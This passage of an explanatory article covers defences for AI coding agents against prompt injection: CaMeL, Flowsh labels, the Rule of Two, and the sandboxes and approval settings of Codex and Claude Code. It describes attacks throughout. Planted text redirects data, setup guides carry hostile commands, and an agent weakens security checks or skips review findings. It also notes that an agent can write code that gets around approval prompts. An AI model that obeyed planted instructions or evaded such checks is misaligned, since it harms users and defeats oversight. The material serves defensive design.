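Mira's installation is awkward for CapScope, which has to predict the commands before any agent has read the guide that lists them. The installation fails if the prediction is too narrow, but a prediction that covers installing packages in general also covers a malicious package. Bouras and colleagues also warn that a permitted command may run untrusted code from the project, so the agent still needs a sandbox.

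### CaMeL: a plan from the request alone

Willison's two-model design doesn't stop a planted instruction from changing where data is sent. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and a planted instruction in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model would then send the document there without having read anything suspicious.

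Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) closes this gap with a system called CaMeL. As Willison describes it, the privileged model writes a short program from the user's request alone. Special software runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a set of policies. Tracking data this way is called information-flow control.

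Suppose Mira asks which version of the invoice program the author of issue 12 is using and when the fix is due, and wants both sent to Tomas, a fellow maintainer. The release date is in the team's private plan. CaMeL might handle the request like this:

| Step in the program | Result | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch issue 12 | The bug report | A stranger | Anyone |
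| Have the quarantined model find the version | A version number | A stranger | Anyone |
| Look up the fix in the release plan | A date | Mira's team | Mira and Tomas |
| Send both to Tomas | A message | Both | Mira and Tomas |

The message combines two values, so only people who may read both of them may read it:

{everyone} ∩ {Mira, Tomas} = {Mira, Tomas}

Mira named Tomas in her request, so he is a trusted recipient and the message goes out. If the issue also contained a planted instruction to publish the release date, the program would not follow it, because it has no step for publishing the date. Even if Mira had also asked for a public reply to the issue, the label would keep the date out of that reply. The stranger can still give a false version number, and Tomas would receive it.

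For the setup guide, the program would read the guide, have the quarantined model extract the commands, and run them. The labels would correctly show that the commands came from strangers, but a policy would still have to determine whether to run them. If the policy blocks the commands, the installation fails. If it requires Mira's approval, it has all the weaknesses of approval prompts. If it allows the commands, the attacker's commands run too.

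When Hu and colleagues later tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, but it completed only 30.9% of the tasks, compared with 61.9% for an undefended agent. They had reduced the number of retries to save computing time, though the original setting had given only about 35%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a separate test of CaMeL in which none of 629 attacks succeeded and the system completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (29.9%). Microsoft's FIDES, which also labels data, completed a wide range of AgentDojo tasks with what *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) calls a modest loss of usefulness.

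None of these tests involved coding, where a fixed plan probably suits the work even less. An agent looking for a bug has to see why one test failed before it can decide what to try next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the next step also depends on what appears. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branching points, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. DeepMind also acknowledges that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that frequent requests for approval would tire them.

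### Labels for terminal commands

Flowsh, the system that Kim and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies information-flow control to the terminal without requiring a fixed plan. Nobody can reliably predict what a terminal command will do, so Flowsh watches it run. It records which files the command opens and which sites it contacts, and works out a label for the result:

label(command) = label(context) ⊔ labels of files opened ⊔ labels of sites contacted

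The symbol ⊔ means combining the labels so that the result is untrusted if any part was untrusted, and only people allowed to read every part may read it. Flowsh holds file changes until the command has finished, then applies them if the rules allow. It checks network requests before sending them, because nobody can undo them afterwards.

In the tests, a command that untrusted text had influenced could change files only in the project folder and a temporary folder. It also couldn't send private data to a site that wasn't entitled to it. Under the same worst-case assumption as before and with no approvals, none of 40 attacks succeeded. The agent completed 61.8% of the terminal tasks, almost as many as with the standard sandbox, and 58.8% of the office tasks. The losses on office tasks were very uneven:

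| Data the office task needed | Completed |
|---|---|
| Trusted only | 18 of 18 runs |
| Some untrusted, nothing private | 6 of 6 |
| Some untrusted, some private | 6 of 27 |

This works fairly well for the setup guide. A public project contains untrusted text but nothing private, so if the agent downloads it through Flowsh, the setup script should be able to fetch packages and work inside the project folder. If the script then opened one of Mira's private files, Flowsh would block its later requests to outside sites.

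However, the protection depends on accurate labels, and the researchers labeled package registries as trusted. If Mira herself names a package that turns out to be malicious, Flowsh would treat it as trusted.

When a program that always decided correctly reviewed blocked actions, the agent completed 88.2% of the office tasks. Flowsh requested approval 1.2 times per completed task, compared with 6.7 times for a lax sandbox that had to request approval for everything it couldn't guarantee. In 39 of the 45 attacks, Flowsh's first request concerned the attack itself. Fewer and more relevant requests should reduce habituation, but Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether people would make better decisions with them.

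### The Rule of Two and the files left behind

Under the Rule of Two, an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things must not also have access to private data or sensitive systems. Mira can meet this rule by installing the charting program on a disposable machine, such as a temporary virtual computer, with none of her files or credentials on it. A harmful step could still wreck the machine or misuse its network connection, but it couldn't steal her files or credentials.

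She runs into difficulty when she wants to use the program with her customers' invoices. Meta lets an agent switch from one permitted pair of properties to another. For example, it can search the internet first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The rule applies to a single session, and a new session starts with an empty context.

Clearing the context is a good way to reset an assistant that only reads and answers, but a coding agent also leaves files behind. A script that an attacker supplied on Monday is still in the folder on Tuesday. If Mira opens that folder in a new session on her laptop, the agent has her private data and can run the script, even though the session has no record of reading anything from outside. Flowsh partly addresses this by storing labels with the files, so that later sessions still treat them as untrusted. The labels have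 no effect on programs that Mira runs outside Flowsh.

Everyday coding also tends to need all three properties at once. An agent fixing a bug in a private project may read public documentation, open confidential code and push its changes to a shared repository. Meta concedes that some useful jobs will be hard to fit within the rule, such as background work where asking a person would be disruptive. A CI agent is a clear example of this kind of work.

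### Harm that needs no escape

A sandbox controls where data can go and which files can change, but it doesn't check whether the code in those files is correct. Mira's agent must be able to edit the invoice program to fix a crash, so if a planted instruction makes it weaken a security check in the same file, the sandbox allows the edit. Mira later merges the change, and her release process, which has privileges the agent never had, sends it to every user.

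Approval prompts have the same gap, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out and the AIShellJack experiments showed. An agent that needs permission to install a package or make a web request can instead write code that does so when the program runs.

A missed review finding is even harder to contain, because the attack succeeds if the agent merely leaves something out. Restricting the agent's tools didn't prevent this in the GitInject tests, and labels don't prevent it either. CaMeL could ensure that a review went to the right pull request and contained no secrets, but the quarantined model that read the code could still leave out a flaw.

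Somebody has to check the work itself to catch these harms. Tests help if the agent couldn't alter them, and a second reviewer, human or automated, helps if they haven't received the same planted text. For the setup guide, a successful installation and a passing test run show that the charting program works, but they don't rule out that it also does something else.

### What the tools enable and what governments advise

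According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has no network access by default, and on a developer's own computer a sandbox typically restricts it to the current project. An approval policy determines when Codex must ask before going beyond these limits. The guide's first step would therefore fail until Mira allowed Codex to connect to the package registry.

*Codex CLI Network Security* (2026) explains that setup scripts, which run before the agent starts, keep their internet access so that they can install the packages a project needs. If Mira copied the guide's steps into such a script, they would run with a network connection that the agent doesn't have.

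Claude Code also includes a sandbox, but as of mid-2026 the user had to open a panel and choose a mode for it. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* presents it partly as a way to avoid constant approval prompts. According to Anthropic, it covers terminal commands but not everything else in a session, including some built-in tools, and it doesn't run directly on Windows. In documentation from October 2025, the default settings let commands write only in the working folder but read almost the entire computer. A developer who leaves the read setting unchanged relies on the sandbox's network limit to prevent commands from sending credentials elsewhere.

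OpenAI's stricter policy for its own staff, described in *Running Codex safely*, makes the sandbox mandatory, allows connections to expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval before Codex contacts unfamiliar ones. A volunteer like Mira has no large company to maintain such a list for her, so she has to write her own.

Government advice also assumes that some attacks will succeed. On May 1, 2026, six agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to TechInformed, it warns organizations against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and advises them to begin with low-risk tasks. TinyFish quotes a passage asking them to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains."

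The UK's NCSC had given more specific advice in December 2025. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that it wants designers to rely on fixed safeguards that limit a model's actions, not only on keeping malicious text away from the model. The NCSC's rule is that a model's privileges should match those of the text's author. The strangers who wrote the setup guide have no rights on Mira's laptop, so an agent following their guide shouldn't have any there either. The disposable machine easily meets this condition because it holds nothing that needs protecting.

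Applying the rule to all of Mira's work would limit the assistant far more, since nearly every bug report she receives comes from a stranger. According to The Record, the NCSC's post mentions one proposed solution whose author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents."
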